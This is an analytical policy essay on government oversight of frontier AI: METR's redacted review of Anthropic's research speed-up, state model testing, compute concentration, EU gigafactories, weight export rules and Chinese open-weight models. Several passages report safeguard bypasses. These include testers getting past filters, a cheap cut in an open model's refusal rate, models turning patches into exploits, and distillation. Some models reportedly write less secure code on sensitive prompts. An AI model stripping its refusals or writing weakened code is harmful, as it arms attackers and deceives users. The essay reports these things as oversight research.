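British MPs have begun to ask whether testing should remain voluntary. In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions for an October hearing. They included whether companies should decide if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, and whether to require pre-release tests and reports of serious incidents, including signs that human control may be failing. A British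 law could make labs submit any model they sell in Britain for testing. It would help less in a conflict like September's, when a lab that obeyed the British government would have had to defy the US government, and might well have delayed its British launch instead.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Neither AISI's tests nor the AI Act gives a government much insight into how a lab is building its next model. METR has done the most detailed outside study of this so far, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI helps build new models, new capabilities will arrive faster, and governments will have less time between learning of a model and needing a rule for it.

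In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

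METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the job and held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

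Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR estimated that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but said this was very uncertain.

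A range that wide would be a poor trigger for a legal restriction. Comparing METR's findings with Anthropic's own reporting is probably more useful to a regulator. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less confident. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but said it was plausible that it had passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

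The public version was therefore not false, but anyone relying on it would have thought the company was further from the threshold than its own staff did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

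METR (2026), an earlier review of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report, found a plainer mistake. The company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, since it considered the report itself inadequate to establish this. A government that had received only the February report would have had the right conclusion, but no easy way to tell that it was poorly supported.

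### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

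Similar terms applied to an earlier study of whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a lab. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published, according to the METR posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Anthropic has a fair reason for keeping the details off the internet. If they would help rivals build stronger models faster, publishing them could worsen the problem that METR was studying. The argument does not obviously extend to governments, which routinely keep commercial and military secrets. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence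 Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that wouldn't publish it either. He also said the refusal reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition before public safety. White did not argue in the letter that the committee might leak the material, though Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians can keep a secret. Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but they have little means of punishing a refusal, especially by a company whose headquarters and records are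 in California. The US Congress is better placed to enforce a demand, and Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks it should subpoena Anthropic.

### Are governments blind?

In the United States, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking ability under the June executive order. Chatham House also cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. People who use a model for real attacks will learn things about it that a laboratory test might miss, and they may know more about its hacking ability than most of Anthropic's staff.

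State testers have also found problems that labs had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI, the American testing centre, had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. Anthropic said in the same month that British and American government testers had found ways past its filters, and that it had then strengthened the filters. But in both cases the companies had invited the testers, and the public learned the results from the companies.

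The record in 2026 is more mixed, since American and British testers both missed a way past Fable's safeguards that Amazon later found. None of these examples shows a government discovering a dangerous capability that a lab had concealed. That is only weak evidence that labs conceal nothing, because an intelligence agency that made such a discovery would probably keep it secret.

State testers have so far been most useful for checking a particular model that a lab has offered them. They have been less able to find out what else a lab has, how quickly it is improving, or what has recently gone wrong. Private evaluators have examined those subjects more closely, at the labs' invitation. Reporting requirements could help governments learn about incidents. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, and the EU already requires such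 reports for the strongest models on its market.

Most countries have neither a testing institute of AISI's quality nor a law like the EU's. They can test a model once it is on sale, which is too late to influence the launch, or get information from allies. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share more information about frontier models and to explore joint evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The most sensitive reports would go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This gives Canada a cheap way to learn what British testers know. But AISI itself knew nothing about Mythos 5.1 in September, so Canada could not have learned about that model from it then.

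## Why can most states not simply build their own frontier models?

A government with its own frontier model would not have to ask a lab or the White House for access, and its testers could examine the model whenever they liked. Few governments have a realistic chance of getting one. Poleg charts the computing power used to train frontier models, with data from the research group Epoch AI, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. A country that wanted to join them would have to pay to train a first model, to run it for users, and soon to train a better one.

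### The cost of keeping up

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and a newer chip that can do twice as many operations per second counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Anthropic probably had more than a million. The OpenAI estimate is fairly solid because the company disclosed how much electricity its data centres could draw. The Anthropic estimate relies partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, its rival.

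OpenAI uses these chips for research, training and serving its customers. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. These totals are a better guide to the cost of a national lab than the price of a single training run, because the lab would also have to pay for failed experiments and for running the finished model.

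OpenAI and Anthropic fund their models partly from sales and partly from investors who expect sales to grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue helps the leaders stay ahead, because a better model brings in more money for the chips that train the next one. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A government could use taxes instead of sales, but it would have to find the money every year, probably for a model that few of its own companies would choose at first.

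A national lab would not necessarily need its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Frontier labs also leave a lot of computing power to other users, since Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most had less than half of the world's total between them at the end of 2025. But a government would have to outbid companies that are already competing hard for chips. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another. Most of the big cloud companies are American, so if a government rented from them, its access would still depend on American law.

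Making the chips at home is harder still. China has the strongest reason to try, because US export controls bar it from buying the best American chips. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

Data centres also need a lot of electricity. OpenAI's could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. European buyers can pay two or three times the American or Chinese price for electricity, according to European Commission analysis reported by the Associated Press and cited by BTW Media. The gap varies a lot between countries and contracts.

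Skilled staff are scarce and expensive. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised his new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". A ministry would struggle to match the pay or the chips. Still, the shortage of staff is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome, because researchers do move if they are given enough computing power. Britain has recruited strong testers for its AI Security Institute, and Mistral's founders left jobs at Google DeepMind and Meta to start a French lab.

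### Who owns the computing power

Private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total capacity of governments and universities grew 1.8-fold a year, while companies' capacity grew 2.7-fold a year.

Ownership is also concentrated among a few companies. Epoch AI calculates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025 and may spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

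Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects it calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI notes that companies, not governments, appear to own most of these projects.

Figures by country are less certain. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* covers 482 large clusters of AI chips whose location and performance are known, and finds 77.6% of their capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China, leaving less than 12% for all other countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*, cites a similar figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which estimates that the two countries together have 90% of global computing power.

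The count of clusters misses many sites, and it records where chips are rather than who controls them. American cloud companies run data centres worldwide, and Chinese companies rent some capacity abroad. A data centre near Frankfurt may therefore count as German even though its owner is subject to American courts. The figures on ownership are more useful for finding out who could cut off a user.

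### A European gigafactory and a site in Texas

The EU has one of the most ambitious public plans to catch up. In July 2026 it invited companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories" (three large and four medium-sized), which are data centres able to train and run very large models. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules from the EU body that runs the competition, require a medium site to have computing power equal to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a large site at least 100,000. Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000.

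OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, is on a different scale. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates its size from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| | Large EU gigafactory (planned) | OpenAI's site in Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 40,000 at first, at least 100,000 at full size | About 1,019,000 |
| Electricity for the computers | Roughly 40 to 80 megawatts at minimum full size | 824 megawatts |
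| Cost | At least €4–5 billion | $31.2 billion |
| In operation | Mid-2028 at first, probably 2029 at full size | First building in September 2025, all eight by November 2026 |

The gigafactory's electricity use is calculated from two sites in Texas. Abilene needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 81 megawatts for 100,000 of them. OpenAI's next site, 20 kilometres away, should need about half as much per H100-equivalent because its chips will be newer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the site will have 3.6 million H100-equivalents, use 1,400 megawatts and cost $53 billion.

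Abilene's first building opened with about 127,000 H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $3.9 billion. A large gigafactory of the minimum size would have less computing power than this one building, of Abilene's eight, and would reach that capacity more than three years later for slightly more money. All seven gigafactories at their minimum sizes would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about three-fifths of Abilene's total. These ratios are approximate, because bidders may offer more than the minimum and the EU uses its own method to compare chips, but the gap is too wide for a better measurement to close. It is also growing, because the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

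The EU is paying for only a small part of the gigafactories. It and the member states promise to buy computing time on them once they open, rather than build them. The EU's purchases from each gigafactory are capped at 17% of the cost of its computing equipment, and the member states must at least match them. Lockwood puts the private share at 66% of the investment, plus all the running costs. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that does not exist yet. OpenAI expected to spend the equivalent of the first €1 billion on computing in about a week.

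The timetable has slipped too. In October the organisers moved the November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no* (2026). The lack of bids may not mean much, since companies often submit complicated bids at the last moment. But in November the organisers moved the deadline for medium sites again, to February 2027, because member states needed more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave the mid-2028 opening date before either delay.

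Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the energy storage firm Skeleton and the cloud firms Nscale and Verda announced a joint bid in November to build one AI gigafactory spread over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Small countries can share the cost this way, but the rules require at least one site to reach the full minimum size on its own.

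### "Weaponized interdependence"

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states can turn shared networks against one another, and called this "weaponized interdependence". International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by connecting where everybody else already is. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out, which they call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect respectively.

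One of the theory's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The theory holds that a state needs both a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States has such laws and agencies for export control, though its authority over hosted models is open to dispute.

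The theory fits some parts of AI better than others. Chips are a strong chokepoint but a poor means of surveillance. Washington can stop future deliveries, but a chip already in a Finnish data centre keeps working, and Nvidia does not normally see what its owner computes with it. A cloud company knows who rents its machines and how many they rent, and it can close an account the same day. A lab that hosts its model can see users' requests, unless its contract says otherwise, and can cut users off within hours, as Anthropic did in June.

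The speed of a cut-off is a poor guide to how long the damage lasts. A company that loses access to a hosted model can often move to another within days or weeks, but a country that cannot buy advanced chips for five years will have trouble training any competitive model.

It also matters whether a user depends on a firm or on the government with jurisdiction over that firm. If Anthropic refuses to serve a French hospital or doubles its prices, the hospital can switch to OpenAI or Google. If the US government bars foreigners from all American frontier models, the hospital loses access to all three, whatever the companies want. Mistral could still serve the hospital because it answers to French and EU law, but it trains its models on American chips.

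Governments outside the United States had worried about this before June, but the order made the danger concrete. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the order had begun an era of weaponising American AI against traditional allies, Osmonbekov reports. Zach Meyers of CERRE, another Brussels think tank, said the order showed that Europe, Canada and others could be "in an extremely vulnerable position", according to Newsday.

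"Weaponising" may be too strong a word for what Washington did, since officials gave a security reason and lifted the ban within weeks. But the ban would have affected foreign users in the same way if its purpose had been to win a trade dispute. Farrell and Newman's argument is about what control of a hub makes possible, so an ally has reason to worry even if it believes the security reason.

The gigafactory rules show how difficult it is to escape American jurisdiction. EuroHPC JU requires the sites' core infrastructure to be immune from foreign laws that reach into Europe, and their data to be immune from foreign export restrictions. But its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation to possible bidders in June that was not legally binding, states that operators who buy American chips must comply with any limits the United States puts on using them. *Europe opens bidding for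 seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) also notes that the chips remain American.

American cloud companies may also become major customers of the gigafactories, and the services they sell from there can fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, points out that the firms large enough to make such sites profitable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The EU requires bidders to plan for a wider mix of customers over time. The EU is still taking a risk, but a gigafactory would be an improvement on a hosted American model, because once the chips are in place, no foreign government could turn off within an afternoon a European model that runs on them.

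Europe has a hub in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In principle, the Netherlands or the EU could threaten to withhold these machines from factories that supply American companies. Withholding them would take effect slowly, since existing machines would keep working, and would leave Europe short of chips too. The threat is more useful as a reason for Washington to negotiate than as something Europe would want to carry out.

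### Sovereignty packages and supply-chain pacts

The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). In June 2026, the European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes plans to boost European AI. The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

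Building more data centres will not necessarily make European states more independent. Operators in Europe often lease new data centre space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because a long contract with one of them makes it easier to recover the investment. The European Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactories access to hardware. BTW Media warns that such letters do not fix a price or a delivery date. They also leave the US government free to restrict exports.

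On 15 November, the State Department announced that the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other governments: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places the declaration within Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI.

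凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the declaration's signatories agreed to diversify their suppliers, respond together to economic coercion, and protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The protections cover software, know-how, raw materials, ports, energy systems and digital platforms. Five working groups will deal with subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and the use of AI in important industries. The declaration does not create a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export limits.

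Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week. Some EU members, though, feared that the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI.

The declaration mainly aims to reduce dependence on China, especially for rare earths and other critical minerals. This dependence is a real problem for America's allies. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fortune that losing Chinese minerals would be "pretty catastrophic" for Europe, and that losing AI models would be similar. The declaration could help with minerals, but press accounts mention no promise of access to American models, so a signatory such as Britain is no safer from an order like the one in June. Membership might bring goodwill in Washington, but Japan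 and Britain were already close allies when the June order shut them out.

The allies are therefore trying both to cooperate with Washington and to depend on it less, as Bitter observes. Bitter's examples of the second effort include the EU's InvestAI programme, which helps finance the gigafactories, and PROQCIMA, a French quantum computing programme. Quantum computers may be worth having, but they will not train a rival to Mythos in the next few years.

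### Does a country need the best model?

These obstacles matter less to a government that can accept a good model instead of the best one. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls quickly. AI chips alone have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, and better training methods reduce the cost much further. A country that stays a year or two behind the frontier can avoid much of the expense. It may not need to train a model from scratch, because it can download and adapt an open-weight model, often a Chinese one.

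Most public services could manage with such a model. A tax office sorting letters or a hospital summarising patients' notes needs a reliable tool that fits local rules and languages and will still be available next month. A gigafactory would be larger than this work requires. Open Future argues that by building for enormous models before the demand exists, the EU is steering European AI towards development that needs them. Some of the money might do more good if it paid for smaller data centres and for people to adapt existing models.

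Another argument for building big is that computing power gives a country leverage. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* suggests that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. This is plausible if American labs come to rely on data centres in Europe. But 600,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the world total roughly tripled that year. By the time the gigafactories open, their share will probably be too small to deter anyone.

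Countries that rely on less capable models have the most trouble in cyber defence. Even if a power company's model finds most of the flaws in its software, an attacker with a better model can find one it missed and break in. Few countries can build a frontier model, so most will need access to someone else's for a limited number of critical defenders, even if they use their own models for everything else.

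## Can rules on circulation work once weights are published?

A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is safe from the kind of order that closed Fable in June. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Once a lab has published weights, deleting the original file does not remove the copies on private computers in many countries, or those that other companies have built into their products under new names.

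A government can still make rules for the people and companies that handle the copies.

| What a government can regulate | Example | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Telling cloud companies to stop offering the model | Anyone who runs a copy on their own machines |
| Public purchasing | Barring the model from government contracts | Firms that sell nothing to the government |
| Products on sale | Making sellers name the models inside their products | Sellers who conceal the model or don't know its origin |
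| Use | Prosecuting someone who breaks into a bank with it | Offenders whom the police can't identify or reach |

Rules on circulation work best on organisations that regulators can find and penalise. A bank will usually obey a ban on a model, but a ransomware gang won't, so a careless ban could take a useful tool from defenders and leave attackers with it. The European Commission can order the recall of a model under the AI Act, but for published weights such an order could at most stop further downloads and hosting in Europe.

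The developer keeps some influence too. It can write a licence, which matters mainly to companies that worry about lawsuits, and it can decide not to publish the next version. Its choice of release date matters most, because it can hold a model back for months while software makers repair the flaws the model can find. To influence that date, a government must act before publication and have authority over the developer. China's government now has that authority over the developers of the best open models. The United States has put the Chinese lab Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

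### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also added a class for model weights, 4E091, to the list of controlled items. The law firm Steptoe described this as the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models whose training had used more than a set amount of computation, a threshold that BIS could adjust.

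A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. Officials would normally have approved exports to a group of favoured countries and refused the rest, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that companies based in the favoured countries could also have received weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule extended to closed models trained abroad on controlled American chips, so US export law could have applied to the weights of a large closed model that a French lab trained in France on Nvidia chips.

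Published weights were exempt. US export rules generally leave out software and technology that anyone can get, and ArentFox Schiff notes that 4E091 also left out most models derived from open ones. Reddie's practical reason is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. The result was still strange, because an American lab would probably have failed to get a licence to send its closed weights to a company in Brazil but needed no licence to post the same file for the whole world, including China. BIS could have closed this gap only by requiring permission before publication, which it did not do.

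The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it, and BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and later a replacement.

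A year later BIS had published neither. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the repeal was still only planned. It also found that the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring a case.

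When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the control list contained a class for closed weights, but the administration had disowned it. The class would have been a poor fit anyway, since Fable's weights were not going abroad. American export law has nothing comparable for published weights because of the exemption. The voluntary framework for new American models does not cover open ones so far either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

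### How far behind are the best open models?

The exemption would matter little if published models were years behind the frontier. Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score on a set of tests.

The latest measurement of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026), puts the best open model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model matched a closed Anthropic model from February on narrow hacking tasks, but on long exercises in simulated networks it only matched a closed Anthropic model from the previous November. AISI's internal tests of earlier open models had found a gap of six to ten months.

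On a broader index of capabilities, open models trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. These figures also cover only closed models that outsiders could test, so open models are further behind what the labs have internally.

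Even so, restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start of months rather than years. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April. In September, an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about five months.

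A bank with a good security team can repair a lot in five months, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to. Open models can also use published repairs to develop attacks on software that has not yet been updated. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

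The safeguards on a published model don't help much against a determined attacker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report estimates that it costs $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The committees also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks within days in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

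### Why Chinese labs give their models away

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Alibaba publishes Qwen, Moonshot publishes Kimi, Zhipu publishes GLM, and DeepSeek and MiniMax publish models under their own names. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from the platform Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). These models are clearly popular, although downloads are a crude measure of use because one copy may serve a single student or millions of customers.

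*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that publishing weights helps the labs commercially by attracting investors and staff. It also helps labs that are short of chips and struggle to serve many users while training the next model, because people who download the weights use their own computers. The Chinese state benefits when foreign companies build on Chinese technology and perhaps buy Chinese cloud services. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said the open ecosystem lets China innovate "close to the frontier" despite its limited computing power.

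China has made openness in AI part of its diplomacy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". That month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

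China's offer looks better after the events of June. The G7's idea of trusted partners would have made access depend on American approval, whereas any government can download a Qwen or GLM model without permission. But China has not promised to keep publishing weights. Webster points out that Xi also told the Shanghai conference to "ensure security and controllability", and that Beijing could at any time stop a Chinese company from releasing weights. Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found their risks acceptable.

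Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors people online so closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might. American and British testers had by then rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in hacking ability, which may have reassured Beijing. Zhipu's newer model weakens that reassurance. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were already warning in July of a possible regulatory shift. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models.

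### Who speaks for China's labs?

Chinese labs say very little in public talks between governments. Zhipu signed the safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, but no Chinese lab has a published report under the G7's Hiroshima code, and none attended the lunch at Evian. At the Shanghai conference, Moonshot promoted Kimi K3 at a booth, while Xi set out the policy. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council in New York in September, but Xi and the commerce ministry gave China's position that week. The labs may well have influence inside the Chinese government, but outsiders have no good way to see it.

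For this reason, direct talks between Washington and Beijing matter more for open models than a lunch with chief executives. In the week of 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for them to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg. The day before the ministry's announcement, Amodei had asked the Security Council for a global alert system, and Altman had asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

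A notification system would suit open weights, since neither government can switch off a published model but both can warn their banks and power companies about it. Advance notice of a dangerous release would be even more useful, but Bessent described his proposal as concerning incidents. Trump seemed to want less than Bessent proposed, writing before he met Xi on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said hours later that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. One of Xi's main requests that week was for looser American controls on chips, which Chinese labs need to keep training open-weight models.

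### Chinese models in American companies

The House committees' report covers the opposite dependence, that of American companies on Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, studied three companies' use of these models for seven months. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only because an independent developer worked it out.

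Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). When companies pay nothing for models, it is hard to track how widely they use them through spending figures. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that AI is worse, because a model can go into many products without any sign of its origin.

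Their argument about tracing is reasonable, but the evidence for dependence is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses to another model almost immediately. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The model may still contain flaws that its developer put there or failed to notice. Bot Mutiny says the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

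The chairmen also accuse Chinese labs of building their models partly on stolen capabilities. They cite an advisory of 8 September in which American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's knowledge. If that is right, hosted access to an American model can also lead indirectly to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Prompt filters and account checks would then matter for controlling open-weight models as well as hosted ones, although they can only slow distillation as long as labs sell answers to millions of people.

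According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product) and a programme to build American open-weight models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

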